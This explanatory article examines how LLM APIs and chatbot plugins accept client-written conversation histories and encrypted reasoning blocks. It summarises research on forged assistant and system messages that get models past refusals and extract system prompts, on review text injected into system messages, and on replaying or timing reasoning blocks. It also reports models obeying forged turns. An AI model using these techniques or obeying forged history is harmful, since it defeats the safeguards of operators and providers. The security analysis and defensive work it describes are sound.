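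The paper doesn't report how often the same models complied without the forged turns, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Some models might well write a profane rant or a fight scene when simply asked. Compliance on the most dangerous topics is stronger evidence, because providers train their models to refuse those requests. The results date from early 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models involved.

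Russinovich and Salem attribute the weakness to the stateless design and propose two fixes. The provider could keep the history on its servers, although storing every user's conversations would be expensive. It could instead sign the history and check the signature when the client sends it back, which they expect to scale better.

In the accompanying Microsoft blog post, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, Russinovich writes that Copilot and ChatGPT are not susceptible, because they keep the conversation on their servers. He also recommends filtering a model's input and output as further protection.

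The statement about ChatGPT applies to the product, not to OpenAI's models. Four of those models complied when the researchers supplied the history. A ChatGPT user writes the user messages, and OpenAI's software adds the replies to the record. A developer with an API key can write the replies too. Storing that developer's history on OpenAI's servers gives the same protection as ChatGPT only if the developer can no longer add assistant messages.

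### The end of prefill

Since then Anthropic has stopped accepting prefills, one kind of client-written assistant text. A prefill is an assistant message placed last in the list, which the model treats as the start of its reply. Anthropic's example is a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant, with three options. The developer adds the prefill "The answer is (", and the model continues with "C".

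Developers used prefills to set the format of an answer or skip an introduction. Anthropic also lists "fewer refusals" among the goals that developers now need another method to achieve. A prefill gives the client more direct control over a reply than a forged message earlier in the history, because the model has to continue from the client's opening even if it would normally open with a refusal.

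Claude 4.6 and later models return an error if a request ends with a prefill. Claude for Operators, an independent log of Anthropic's releases, dates the first of them, Opus 4.6, to 5 February 2026. Anthropic's API guide gives no reason for the change, so it can't be assumed to be a response to Russinovich and Salem. Some older models still accept prefills, but Anthropic is phasing these models out. It has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and deprecated Opus 4.5.

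For structured data, developers can instead supply a schema that the reply must follow. For other formats, they can put instructions in the system prompt, but this doesn't guarantee how the reply will begin. Anthropic therefore tells them to check the text in their own code. It can also cost more. In Anthropic's examples, the prefilled answer to the ant question used one output token, while a newer model, which reasons before answering, used 32.

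After the change, conversations ending with an assistant message caused silent failures or malformed requests in Agno, a framework for building agents. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes the fix, which automatically adds a user message to the end of such conversations. The assistant message stays in place, but the model replies to the added user message instead of continuing the assistant message. Anthropic's change stops clients from choosing the first words of a reply, but they can still write earlier assistant messages, as Russinovich and Salem did.

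### Why developers edit history

The simplest reason to edit a history is to teach the model by example. A developer who wants customer complaints sorted into categories can put three invented complaints before the real one, each followed by an assistant message giving the right category. The model then tends to follow the pattern. These exchanges never took place, but nobody is misled in a way that harms them.

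Long conversations need shortening, partly because a model can process only a limited number of tokens in one request, including its reply. Cost is another reason. If each exchange adds *t* tokens, the history that a model has to read over *n* requests adds up to

`t × n × (n − 1) / 2` tokens.

At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the history included in 100 requests totals 4.95 million tokens. At the $8 per million that Anthropic charges for input to Claude Fable 5.2, this costs about $40, before any discount for text the provider has cached. If the developer replaces old messages with a summary whenever the history reaches 20,000 tokens, the total can't exceed 2 million tokens, or $16, plus the cost of writing the summaries.

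Shortening a conversation's history is called compaction. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* describes compaction by the client as the most likely reason existing programs conflict with the company's new check on reasoning blocks. Other programs conflict with it because they insert reminders into earlier turns or change the list of tools partway through. Anthropic now offers server-side compaction in beta, and OpenAI offers it too. A provider that compacts the history itself knows exactly what changed, so it can support shorter histories without accepting arbitrary ones from the client.

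Some edits make a conversation safer. Before sending the next request, a developer can delete a password the user pasted into the chat, or a malicious instruction that entered an agent's history from a web page. If the provider required an unaltered history, the instruction would stay in the model's context for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the help article, covers both cases and advises developers to also remove the reasoning that came after the deleted text.

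The same guide explains how to move a conversation between models. A program may choose a cheaper model for easy questions, or try a second model after the first refuses. It can also use another company's model for a turn, and Claude then receives an assistant message that Anthropic's systems have never seen. Anthropic couldn't check a MAC on that message, because it wouldn't have the other company's secret key. It could check a public-key signature, but the companies would first have to agree on a format and on whose replies to trust.

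### Flaw or feature

A developer who writes an assistant message usually takes nothing from anyone, unlike the shopper who changed a hidden price. The developer is already entitled to tell the model how to behave in a system message, which carries more authority than the assistant's past replies. Inventing replies is another way to give the same instruction. If a developer wants a chatbot to answer in rhyme, it makes no difference to OpenAI or Anthropic whether the developer asks for rhyme or makes up three rhyming replies.

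Developers have no right to override the provider's own safety rules. An editable history weakens those rules to the extent that a model treats an earlier reply as a sign that the next one is acceptable. The provider can't tell from the request whether an invented reply is meant as an example or as a forged precedent, because both have the same format and role label.

Providers can also defend against forged histories without signatures, which may not be the best defense. A shop can look up a price again instead of checking a signature on the price the client sends back, and a model likewise makes a new decision with every reply. The provider can train the model to judge the current request on its merits, whatever the assistant appears to have said before, and can filter the output without relying on the history. In Russinovich and Salem's tests, Llama 2 resisted every forged history without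 any integrity check.

The other 16 models are a reason not to rely on training alone. A model also can't ignore its earlier replies, because without them it can't resolve a reference to "the second option" or identify the plan the user has just accepted. Training has to teach it to use the assistant's messages as information without treating them as permission, and a user can attack that distinction many times with little effort.

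A provider could also tag its model's replies, continue to accept untagged ones and show the model which replies are tagged. The developer's invented complaints would still work as examples, but the model would have reason to treat an untagged reply as the developer's text rather than its own. The provider would have to add a new marker to the chat template, since the existing markers identify only the role, and train the model to respect the new marker. The tags would also need the same kind of binding as signed tokens.

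Since 20 October 2026, companies that resell access to Claude or build platforms on it can tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, so Anthropic can restrict a customer who breaks the rules instead of the whole platform. Honest developers can still edit the conversation history, but Anthropic can act only after it notices the misuse, and a banned customer may come back under another name. Anthropic reports that campaigns to copy its models' abilities have used thousands of fake accounts.

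### What storage costs in privacy

If the provider stores the history, it also stores whatever users have typed. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, though a developer can switch this off by setting `store` to false. The 30-day limit doesn't apply to messages in a stored conversation or to responses attached to one. According to OpenAI's reference, deleting a conversation doesn't delete its messages, so a company that has promised to erase a customer's chat can't assume that deleting the conversation is enough.

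Many businesses avoid the problem with zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies after answering. Providers may still keep some related data. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that look for misuse.

Zero retention conflicts with stored history. Parallel, a smaller provider whose API follows OpenAI's format, turns off stored conversations for customers with zero retention, because an identifier would have no earlier response to refer to. OpenAI's WebSocket mode works with zero retention because the server keeps recent responses only in the connection's memory. But if a response is no longer there, the program has to resend the full history, so it still needs its own copy, which it can edit.

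Providers have also begun to require retention so that they can look for misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days for the company's most capable models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's cloud service blocks requests to models with such a requirement if the customer has chosen to have no data retained.

Business customers objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic had reversed its policy less than three months after introducing it, and that OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' text. Anthropic's reversal was partial, since its release notes of 9 November still require 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows zero retention on these models only with the company's express authorization.

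Keeping logs for safety doesn't by itself protect a conversation's integrity. A provider with a month of genuine replies in its logs can still accept a forged reply in the next request unless it checks the request against those logs. It could do this, at least for recent conversations on the same account, but it would have to distinguish forgeries from legitimate edits.

Signed history has a clear advantage here because the provider needs to keep only a key. A MAC would protect the history as well as a public-key signature would, and it would be better for privacy because outsiders who obtained a leaked transcript couldn't use it to prove that the model's replies were authentic.

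### Open-weight models

All of these measures depend on a server that the user doesn't control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The person running it also controls the software that formats the conversation, so they can put any text after the assistant's marker, including the start of the next reply. No company receives the request, so none can reject prefills the way Anthropic does.

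Russinovich and Salem tested 18 models, 11 of which have open weights, so their two repairs would protect at most the other seven from a determined user. They acknowledge this limit and suggest that developers could modify open models to reject any history without a valid signature.

That would be difficult to enforce. A local model's new replies would need signatures too, or the conversation couldn't continue past the first turn. If the signing key is on the user's computer, the user can extract it and sign a forgery. If the key stays with the developer, every reply has to go to the developer's server for a signature, which removes much of the reason for running a model locally. Someone with the parameters can also retrain the model until it no longer checks.

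A company that hosts an open-weight model behind an API can store or sign histories like any other provider. This protects the company's service, but a customer who wants to forge a history can download the model and run it without either safeguard.

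## Website chatbots that keep the history in the browser

A developer with an API key is allowed to write the assistant's side of a conversation, but a visitor using the chat window on a shop's website is not. On thousands of sites, visitors could do it anyway, because the chatbot kept the conversation in the browser and its server used whatever the browser sent back. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) measured how common this was and how much a visitor could gain from it.

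The researchers studied plugins, ready-made add-ons that let a site owner set up a chatbot without programming. They left out the expensive systems that large companies buy, such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they consider less prone to these flaws. They found 116 candidates in the WordPress marketplace, seven of which met their criteria, and added ten commercial plugins that work on any site. Each of the 17 leaves a recognizable trace in a page's code, so the team could look for it in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive for August 2024 covered 38.3 million domains, and 10,417 of them had one of the plugins. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474. Users included universities, local governments and international airports.

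### Where the plugins kept the conversation

The WordPress plugins call the model from the site's own server, with an API key that the site owner pays for. The commercial ones send each message through the plugin company's servers. In both cases, there is normally a server that could store the conversation.

Three plugins hold a connection open for the whole chat and keep the state with it. The other 14 use ordinary HTTP requests, so they have to store the history between messages. Kaya and colleagues found that some store it on the site's or the plugin company's server, while others leave it with the model provider, for instance in OpenAI's Threads feature. Eight plugins keep it in the browser, which sends back some or all of it with each new message.

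None of the eight plugins checked whether the history had changed, so a visitor could rewrite the assistant's replies or invent new ones. In seven of the eight, a visitor could also add system messages, which the model treated as instructions from the operator. About 8,000 of the sites in the 2024 archive used one of these eight plugins. When the team visited 200 sites with any of the 17 plugins, only 125 had a chatbot that answered. At that rate, about 5,000 of the 8,000 sites would have a working chatbot.

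An operator was unlikely to notice a forgery. The plugins' dashboards showed the chatbot's original greeting even if the visitor had replaced it, and they left out system messages. With three of the plugins, the operator could find the forged messages in OpenAI's logs, but only if they knew to look there. The shopping carts of 2000 had a similar problem because they copied the altered price into the shop's records.

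One of the eight plugins had a worse flaw. It called OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the site owners' API keys on more than 130 sites. Checking the history wouldn't have helped those owners, because anyone with the key could use the model without the chatbot.

### What a forged history adds

Kaya and colleagues first tested live chatbots on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin. They tried to get each chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Asking directly worked on 1 percent of the sites. Asking after a forged system message worked on 56 percent, and asking after a forged assistant message worked on 55 percent. Together, the two kinds of forged message produced prompts from 219 sites, or 73 percent. The team had no original prompts for comparison, so it counted any answer with at least three sentences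 typical of a system prompt as a success.

Most of the prompts contained nothing sensitive. About three-quarters were small variations on public templates, usually with the business's name and address added. They were useful mainly as evidence of what operators wanted, and 97 percent included an instruction to decline off-topic questions.

For the controlled experiments, the team built its own chatbot for a shop that sells water bottles and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The simulated attacker had three goals. The first was again to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. The second was to make it write code, which would let a stranger use the model at the shop's expense. The third was to misuse a tool that notified staff on Slack, a workplace messaging service, when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attacker wanted the tool to post a link of their choosing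 in a channel that the whole company reads.

The attacker's instruction arrived as an ordinary user message, a forged assistant message or a forged system message. The team also varied the system prompt. The basic one told the model to act as a sales agent, the hardened one also forbade tasks outside that role, and the strictest one mentioned coding by name. Each model had ten attempts at every combination. The average success rates, in percent, were:

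| Attacker's goal | System prompt | User message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Basic | 28 | 41 | 54 |
| | Hardened | 0 | 38 | 60 |
| | Coding forbidden | 1 | 42 | 60 |
| Write code | Basic | 10 | 59 | 98 |
| | Hardened | 0 | 38 | 62 |
| | Coding forbidden | 0 | 15 | 24 |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Basic | 37 | 48 | 30 |
| | Hardened | 38 | 67 | 40 |
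| | Coding forbidden | 37 | 71 | 60 |

The last column covers only OpenAI's five models, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two columns. Anthropic's and Google's models accepted only one system message, and a second usually caused an error. This limit provided accidental protection, which has since weakened because Anthropic's newer models accept system messages partway through a conversation.

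Kaya and colleagues report a three- to eightfold increase in unwanted behavior, such as writing code, but the increase varies widely from test to test. With the basic prompt, a forged assistant message made the chatbot write code about six times as often as a user message did. With the hardened prompt, a user message never worked, so the ratio is undefined, but a forged assistant message still succeeded 38 percent of the time. For the Slack tool, results differed greatly between models. Google's three models followed the attacker's instructions every time they came in a user message, so forgery could not raise the success rate. Claude Sonnet 4 followed them in none of 30 attempts with a user message and in all 30 with a forged assistant message.

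The team chose the most effective of five wordings for each attack but didn't try more advanced methods. Providers have also released newer models since then, so the gap between forged and ordinary messages is more informative than any single percentage. Providers train models to rank system messages above user messages, and a plugin that lets visitors choose the role makes that training much less useful.

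### What hardened prompts did and didn't prevent

When visitors could write only user messages, no model with a hardened prompt wrote code for them, and almost none revealed its instructions. Forging messages weakened this protection but did not remove it. When the prompt explicitly forbade coding, a forged system message worked 24 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent under the basic prompt.

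Hardening the system prompt didn't protect the Slack tool, and forged messages succeeded more often with the hardened prompts than with the basic one. Kaya and colleagues conclude that securing the system prompt and securing the tool instructions are largely separate matters. One likely reason the hardening failed is that sending notifications was part of the chatbot's job, so a rule against unrelated tasks didn't apply.

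They then had a language model rewrite the tool's instructions with explicit limits, such as using only the channel the operator had chosen. This cut the success rate by 40 to 75 percent. If the channel is always the same, though, the server's code can fill it in and ignore the model's choice.

The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the team found 144 of the plugin's chatbots using them. Site owners had added tools themselves to 42 of these chatbots, for purposes such as tracking orders.

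Keeping every plugin's history on a server would still leave another weakness. Fifteen of the 17 plugins can copy text from the site's pages to help the model answer questions, and they don't separate the owner's text from customer reviews. Seven of them give this text to the model as a system message, so a customer who writes a review can put words into a system message without altering the history. On 13 of 100 randomly chosen shopping sites, the chatbot could already repeat details from reviews. Kaya and colleagues recommend labelling copied text as tool output, which resisted attacks best in their tests, though some still worked.

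### How the vendors responded

The team told the makers of all eight plugins about the forged histories in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved its message handling to the server. In April 2025, about 7,600 of the roughly 13,300 sites using one of the eight plugins had that one, so one vendor's fix covered more than half of the sites.

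The second most popular plugin still accepted forged messages when the paper appeared in November 2025, but logged a warning when it detected them. Its developer had explained that some workflows depend on modifying messages. The other six developers had either not replied or not fixed the problem, whereas most of the shopping-cart vendors had at least improved their products within 45 days. Security researchers had published more than ten traditional vulnerabilities in each of two affected WordPress plugins, but nobody had reported this one in nearly two years.

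The same objection is reasonable when a model provider wants to reject edited histories, because its customers have good reasons to edit them. On a website, the operator should be the one making those edits, and can do so in server code that visitors can't reach.

A visitor needs to write their own messages, and perhaps to reword a question and continue from there. The server can allow rewording by accepting the new text and an identifier for the stored message it replaces. A visitor never needs to write the operator's instructions or the assistant's replies, so the server can refuse both without guessing the visitor's intentions.

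Kaya and colleagues suggest storing the history on a server or with the model provider, or having the server sign its messages. Provider storage works better here than for developers, because the visitor has no API key and can't add assistant messages to the store. Signing suits a plugin without a database, as long as the signature covers the whole conversation rather than each message separately.

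### Toolkits that send the whole history

Developers who build their own chat window often start from a toolkit whose defaults determine what the browser sends. In the AI SDK, a library from the hosting company Vercel, the browser component `useChat` sends the chat's identifier and messages on every turn. The AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* explains that the server keeps nothing between requests in this standard pattern, and it calls the history "client-controlled input".

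The library also offers a validator that compares messages with schemas, which define the format of tool calls and other structured data, according to the AI SDK page *validateUIMessages*. A forged reply in the right format passes because a schema doesn't specify who wrote the message. One example on that page validates an assistant message and a weather report that the programmer typed by hand.

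AI SDK's *Chatbot Message Persistence* shows a safer arrangement, in which the browser sends only the newest message and the server loads the earlier ones from its own store. The guide recommends this for smaller requests and better performance, not for security. Its example code, which leaves out authorization for simplicity, doesn't check that the new message has the role "user" or that the visitor owns the chat. A developer who copies it has to add both checks.

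The security company Aikido reports that versions of Vercel's AI SDK up to 6.0.169 silently accepted forged system messages in the message list. Version 7 rejects system messages there by default, but forged assistant messages still get through. Its migration guide warns developers to allow system messages only in histories that users can't edit.

The AI SDK can check the origin of one kind of data, the approvals users give before a tool carries out a sensitive action. The release note *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202* describes a flaw that let a client forge an approved tool call and choose what the tool would do. The fixed version rechecks the call's format and whether it needs approval. If the developer sets a secret key, the server also adds an HMAC to each approval request, which covers the tool's name, the call's identifier and the input, but not the rest of the conversation. Without the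 key, a client can still forge an approval.

CopilotKit, another toolkit, uses AG-UI, an open protocol that connects chat windows to agents. The working draft of AG-UI version 1.1 requires the client to send the conversation so far and the agent to treat it as the complete history. The agent's server rejects malformed input, but the message format defined in CopilotKit's *Messages* has only a role label and an optional name to identify the author, and the client fills in both.

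CopilotKit can also store conversations. By default, the server keeps them only in memory, so a restart erases them, according to CopilotKit's *Thread & History Lifecycle*. The guide presents storage as a way to bring a conversation back to the screen and does not mention comparing the stored messages with those the browser sends.

Microsoft advises developers not to let browsers connect directly to an AG-UI server. In its recommended design, another server accepts only the user's text and builds the message list itself. The lack of proof of where messages came from then matters less, because the operator controls both ends of the AG-UI connection.

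Pydantic AI, a Python framework for agents, accepts histories from both toolkits' protocols and removes some of the dangerous parts. According to Pydantic's *Overview*, the framework replaces the client's system messages with the operator's and drops tool calls that have no result. It still lets other assistant messages through, and the *Overview* advises developers who need conversation integrity to store the history on the server.

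Even this limited filter has failed. OSV's *CVE-2026-65975* (2026) records a flaw that let a forged tool call escape removal. The software identified the last message before it had finished deleting messages, so it inspected the wrong one. According to Rapid7, a client could then run a tool with its own input, unless the tool required approval. Versions 1.107.1 and 2.5.0 fix the flaw. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, the guidance for another framework, warns that removing forged tool calls doesn't make a history safe, because forged text and tool results still reach the model.

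Agno avoids most of this filtering. Its AG-UI adapter takes the last user message from the request and doesn't import the rest of the client's transcript into the server's history. A developer who wants the agent to remember earlier messages has to set up a database for them.

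## Encrypted reasoning blocks returned to the client

Model providers accept most of a conversation from the client without checking who wrote it, but they do protect the model's reasoning. Recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide it from developers but send it to the developer's program in encrypted form, as a reasoning block. The program returns the block with later requests, much as a browser returned ASP.NET's ViewState to the server.

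### Why the client carries it

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for hiding a model's reasoning. Competitors could train their own models on it, which is called distillation. The reasoning may also contain private data, or dangerous details that the model left out of its answer.

When a model calls a tool, it has to stop while the client runs the tool, and the result arrives in a new request, possibly at a different machine. This complicates keeping the reasoning on the provider's servers, which would be the simplest way to hide it. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the encrypted block to a "save state" that lets the model continue from where it stopped. Without the block, the new request would include the model's tool call but not its reasons for making it.

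The provider could store the reasoning between requests, but not for customers with zero data retention. If the client holds the reasoning, the provider doesn't have to retain these customers' data, and the model can still build on its earlier work.

OpenAI seems to treat storage and encrypted reasoning as alternatives. *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a thread on its developer forum, shows how a program requests encrypted reasoning with storage turned off. In another thread, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer requested the encrypted reasoning of a stored response and got an error. The developer wanted to move conversations between projects and continue them after OpenAI's 30-day storage period ended.

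### One block in two turns

Anthropic illustrates the process with a question about the weather in Paris. If the user then asks about tomorrow, the block from the first answer makes this journey:

1. The program sends the question and a description of a tool called `get_weather`.
2. The model reasons about the question and calls the tool. The server encrypts the full reasoning, puts it in a field called `signature`, and returns the block along with the tool call.
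3. The program runs the tool, which reports 20°C and sun. It sends back the question, the block, the tool call and the result.
4. The server checks and decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning back into the model's input. The model tells the user the weather, which ends the first turn.
5. The user asks about tomorrow, and the program sends the whole list again, including the block.
6. With a newer model, the server restores the old reasoning once more and charges for it as input. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and some other older models, it discards the block, because the turn the block came from is over.

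The block also has a readable field for a summary of the reasoning, which a separate model writes. On most newer models this field is empty unless the developer asks for the summary. If a client writes its own text into an empty field, the server ignores that text and uses the encrypted copy of the reasoning.

### Altered and missing blocks

Anthropic and Google both use "signature" for what is actually encrypted reasoning with a built-in integrity check. As of July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues knew of no provider that had described its cryptography in detail. They infer that the blocks use authenticated encryption that also authenticates a readable header, which may identify the model, version and key.

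| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | `signature` | `encrypted_content` | `thoughtSignature` |
| Location | In a separate reasoning block | In a separate reasoning item | Attached to part of the reply, such as a tool call |
| If the client alters it | Error | Error | Google tells developers to return it exactly as received |
| If the client omits it | Anthropic requires it while a tool call is in progress, but usually not afterwards | Continuing may be possible, but tool calls may fail | Error for a tool call in the current turn, but not for plain text |

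OpenAI's last entry, the least certain, comes from *Codex App*, a thread about OpenAI's coding agent. A contributor suggested repairing a broken conversation by deleting the reasoning from the saved file, but expected tool calls to cause the next failure.

Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists separate errors for a shortened or altered signature and for changes to the blocks in the latest assistant message. The second error usually comes from a programming mistake. When Anthropic withholds reasoning for safety reasons, that reasoning arrives in a special type of block, and a program that keeps only the ordinary type will drop it without warning.

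Google mainly checks for missing signatures. Its *Thought signatures* explains that when a Gemini 3 model makes a series of tool calls, each step of the current turn must include its signature. If the model makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature. Google doesn't check earlier turns. It also publishes a dummy value that developers can use in place of a signature to skip the check, for instance when another company's model made the call.

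Anyone can therefore present an invented tool call as Gemini's own. Unlike a forged login token, an invented call doesn't give access to anyone else's account. Google discourages the dummy value because the model performs worse without its reasoning. The rule helps honest developers get good answers but doesn't secure the conversation.

### Genuine blocks in the wrong place

*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, May 2026) reports a weekend of experiments with OpenAI's and Anthropic's encrypted reasoning blocks. Green, a cryptographer, was setting up an agent and got an error message about a signature on the model's thinking. Green reasoned that if the providers were checking for tampering, then tampering must matter.

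Every change to the encrypted data produced an error, and so did mixing fields from different blocks. The providers had avoided ASP.NET's mistake of encrypting data without checking its integrity. But they accepted unaltered blocks from earlier in the conversation, from other conversations and from other accounts. OpenAI also accepted blocks from its other models, while Anthropic was stricter about this.

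Acceptance shows only that the server could decrypt the block. The model might still not have used it, and in most of Green's tests the replayed blocks had no visible effect. In one of the exceptions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, Green replayed the block in a new session on a different account, and the number turned up there. However, when Green had told the model not to reveal the data, it mostly withheld it in the new session too, and Green didn't manage to extract secrets by replaying blocks.

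Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single global key for all its customers. If so, one stolen key would decrypt everyone's reasoning, which would be a particular concern for customers with zero retention. But the results would be the same if a provider had many keys and identified the right one in each block's header. The results do show that neither provider was checking which account a block came from. An audience claim makes this kind of check possible for a signed token.

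If a website's chatbot lets visitors add structured data to the conversation, a visitor could insert an encrypted block of reasoning from their own account. The website's operator can't read the block, and a filter that looks for suspicious text won't find any.

Green also found a leak that better key management wouldn't fix. When a model reasons about a secret, the length of the reasoning may depend on the secret. A client can see the size of the block and the number of tokens, and anyone using a chat window can measure the delay. Green used this leak, which resembles ASP.NET's padding oracle, to recover secrets from a test application's instructions, although the model never stated them.

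Green reported both problems to the companies. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the results, and Green's scripts reached it too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in either, but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green found that answer reasonable, except that it relied on application developers. He still recommended that providers stop blocks from working in other sessions or accounts.

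### The LiteLLM incident

OpenAI had rejected some blocks from other accounts three months earlier. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes failures in February involving LiteLLM, a program that spreads requests across several model deployments. The failures affected customers whose deployments belonged to different OpenAI organizations or different regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The first request in a conversation always worked. If LiteLLM sent the next one to a deployment with a different API key, OpenAI's software rejected it with the message that the organization in the encrypted content did not match.

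More deployments meant more errors. If the router chooses at random among *N* deployments that all belong to different organizations, a follow-up request goes to the wrong one with probability (N − 1) / N, which is half the time with two deployments and 80 percent with five. Owners of ASP.NET server farms copied one key to every server, but LiteLLM's customers couldn't do the same across deployments because they didn't have OpenAI's keys.

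LiteLLM could already keep all of a user's requests on one deployment, but with N deployments that would have reduced the user's capacity to 1/N. Instead, the router labels each block with the deployment it came from. When the block comes back, the router removes the label and forwards the request to that deployment. The label has no MAC, so it can serve as a routing hint but not as proof of origin.

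LiteLLM's first fix labelled only complete replies, but many programs receive replies as a stream of small pieces. Users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which reads the stream, kept getting errors until a second fix on 3 March.

Kankute and colleagues say that each organization has its own encryption key. The error message doesn't prove this. The server has to read the organization's identifier to report that the organizations differ, but it could also do so if OpenAI used one key for everybody and put the identifier inside the protected data. A contributor to the thread *Codex App* also noticed that the server seemed to read this identifier instead of failing to decrypt. The user who started the thread had reached the usage limit on a ChatGPT login and switched to an API key. The user got the same error, couldn't resume the conversation, and found that pasting the text into a new one lost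 too much.

These errors are hard to reconcile with Green's successful replays between OpenAI accounts. OpenAI may have checked the organization only for some models or services, or it may have stopped checking between February and May, but neither report confirms either explanation. The incident does show that the kind of restriction Green wanted can break legitimate programs that use more than one account.

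### Secrets in published blocks

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported recovering readable reasoning from 315,320 blocks in public repositories, where developers had shared records of their sessions. The recovered text contained 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data. The developers couldn't have removed this material, because they couldn't read the blocks. Panfilov and colleagues propose cryptographic and system-level repairs, and note that a provider could reject any block returned outside its original conversation or to a model that didn't produce it. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the paper's statement that all the providers acknowledged the report and that the same attacks then stopped working.

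### Preserved thinking

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with new limits on where a reasoning block works, which it calls preserved thinking. Anthropic says the limits are meant to make distillation harder. People who copy its models often edit earlier turns of a conversation to get the model to print its hidden reasoning. Anthropic also argues that a rival model trained on that reasoning may gain abilities without the safeguards that prevent misuse.

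The main new limit is what Anthropic calls the prefix check. The server accepts a block only if the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message are the same as when the model produced it. Anthropic treats the format as private, but a server could do this by including a fingerprint of the history in the data it authenticates:

`tag = MAC(key, reasoning ‖ H(system prompt ‖ tools ‖ earlier messages))`

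with separators between the parts. Suppose a conversation has ten messages, and messages 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 are replies that each contain a block. If the client edits message 5, the blocks in messages 6, 8 and 10 fail, because message 5 is part of their history. The blocks in messages 2 and 4 still pass. Adding an eleventh message doesn't affect any of the blocks, so a program that only adds to the end of a conversation never fails the check.

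The server also notices gaps in the reasoning, so a client can't leave out one block and keep those on either side of it.

When a block fails the check, the API rejects the request with an error that usually names what changed, such as the system prompt or a missing message. Developers can have the server drop the failed blocks instead. The request then succeeds, but the model answers without that reasoning, and the response lists the dropped blocks.

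How strictly Anthropic applies the check depends on the model and on the age of the account. Anthropic's *Release notes* and its help article give these dates and rules:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Older accounts | Block works only in its own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Enforced | Not enforced by default | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Enforced | Not enforced by default | No |
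| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Enforced | Not enforced by default | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Enforced | Not enforced by default | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Enforced | Enforced | Yes |

Anthropic first enforced the check on new accounts because it sees most distillation-related abuse there. Where it doesn't enforce the check, a block with a changed history still reaches the model. Since 14 September, developers with older accounts can have the API report such blocks, so they can find out, before enforcement causes errors, which of their programs edit the history. Microsoft also gave existing sites time to adapt before it made the ViewState check compulsory.

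#### Limits on models and accounts

Anthropic also limits which models can read a block, and on its newer models reasoning generally passes only from a less capable model to a more capable one. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Claude Opus 5.5, but not vice versa. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks and those of many other models, but no other model can read theirs. Older models such as Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 can still read each other's blocks. Anthropic says the restriction is meant to keep reasoning from advanced models out of less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

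Blocks from Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one, such as another account under the same parent organization. Someone who finds a leaked transcript therefore can't use its hidden reasoning in an unrelated account. The limit also stops distillers from moving their collected transcripts to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. For several models, the server can also ignore blocks from another account that is no longer in good standing.

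If the model or account doesn't match, the server drops the block and the request continues. Only a changed history causes an error. This distinction seems sensible because a router can switch models or accounts without the developer's program doing anything, whereas history usually changes because someone's code changed it. The disadvantage is that developers may not notice the lost blocks, since the only signs may be slower answers and a higher bill. LiteLLM's customers, by contrast, knew immediately that something was wrong.

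### Ordinary text remains unsigned

The prefix check protects the reasoning from changes to the conversation, but it doesn't protect the conversation itself, because the user's messages and the model's visible replies have no signatures of their own. A client can rewrite all of them and send the result if it removes every reasoning block or has the server drop the blocks that fail the check. The model then loses its earlier reasoning, but that may not matter to someone forging a history to get around a refusal, since invented replies never had any reasoning.

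A valid block is also weak evidence of who wrote the messages before it. Suppose a client opens a conversation with an invented question and an invented answer, then asks a real question. The model reasons about the real question, and the server ties the new block to the history it received, including the invented answer. If the client doesn't change the history after that, every later check will pass, because the checks only detect changes made since the model read it.

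Anthropic has a legitimate reason to allow turns that Claude didn't write, since developers may use another company's model for a turn. They add that turn at the end as ordinary text and tool calls, and Claude's earlier reasoning blocks remain valid.

The check also doesn't cover text after the last block, because that text isn't part of any block's history. A client can therefore change the model's most recent answer and keep the reasoning that led to it. A client can also replay an earlier version of the conversation, without a later refusal, and all the remaining blocks will pass.

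These gaps matter less for Anthropic's stated purpose, because someone who wants the hidden reasoning needs the server to decrypt a block, and the check limits the contexts in which it will do so. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say how much distillation the change has prevented. A competitor can still train a model on Claude's visible answers.
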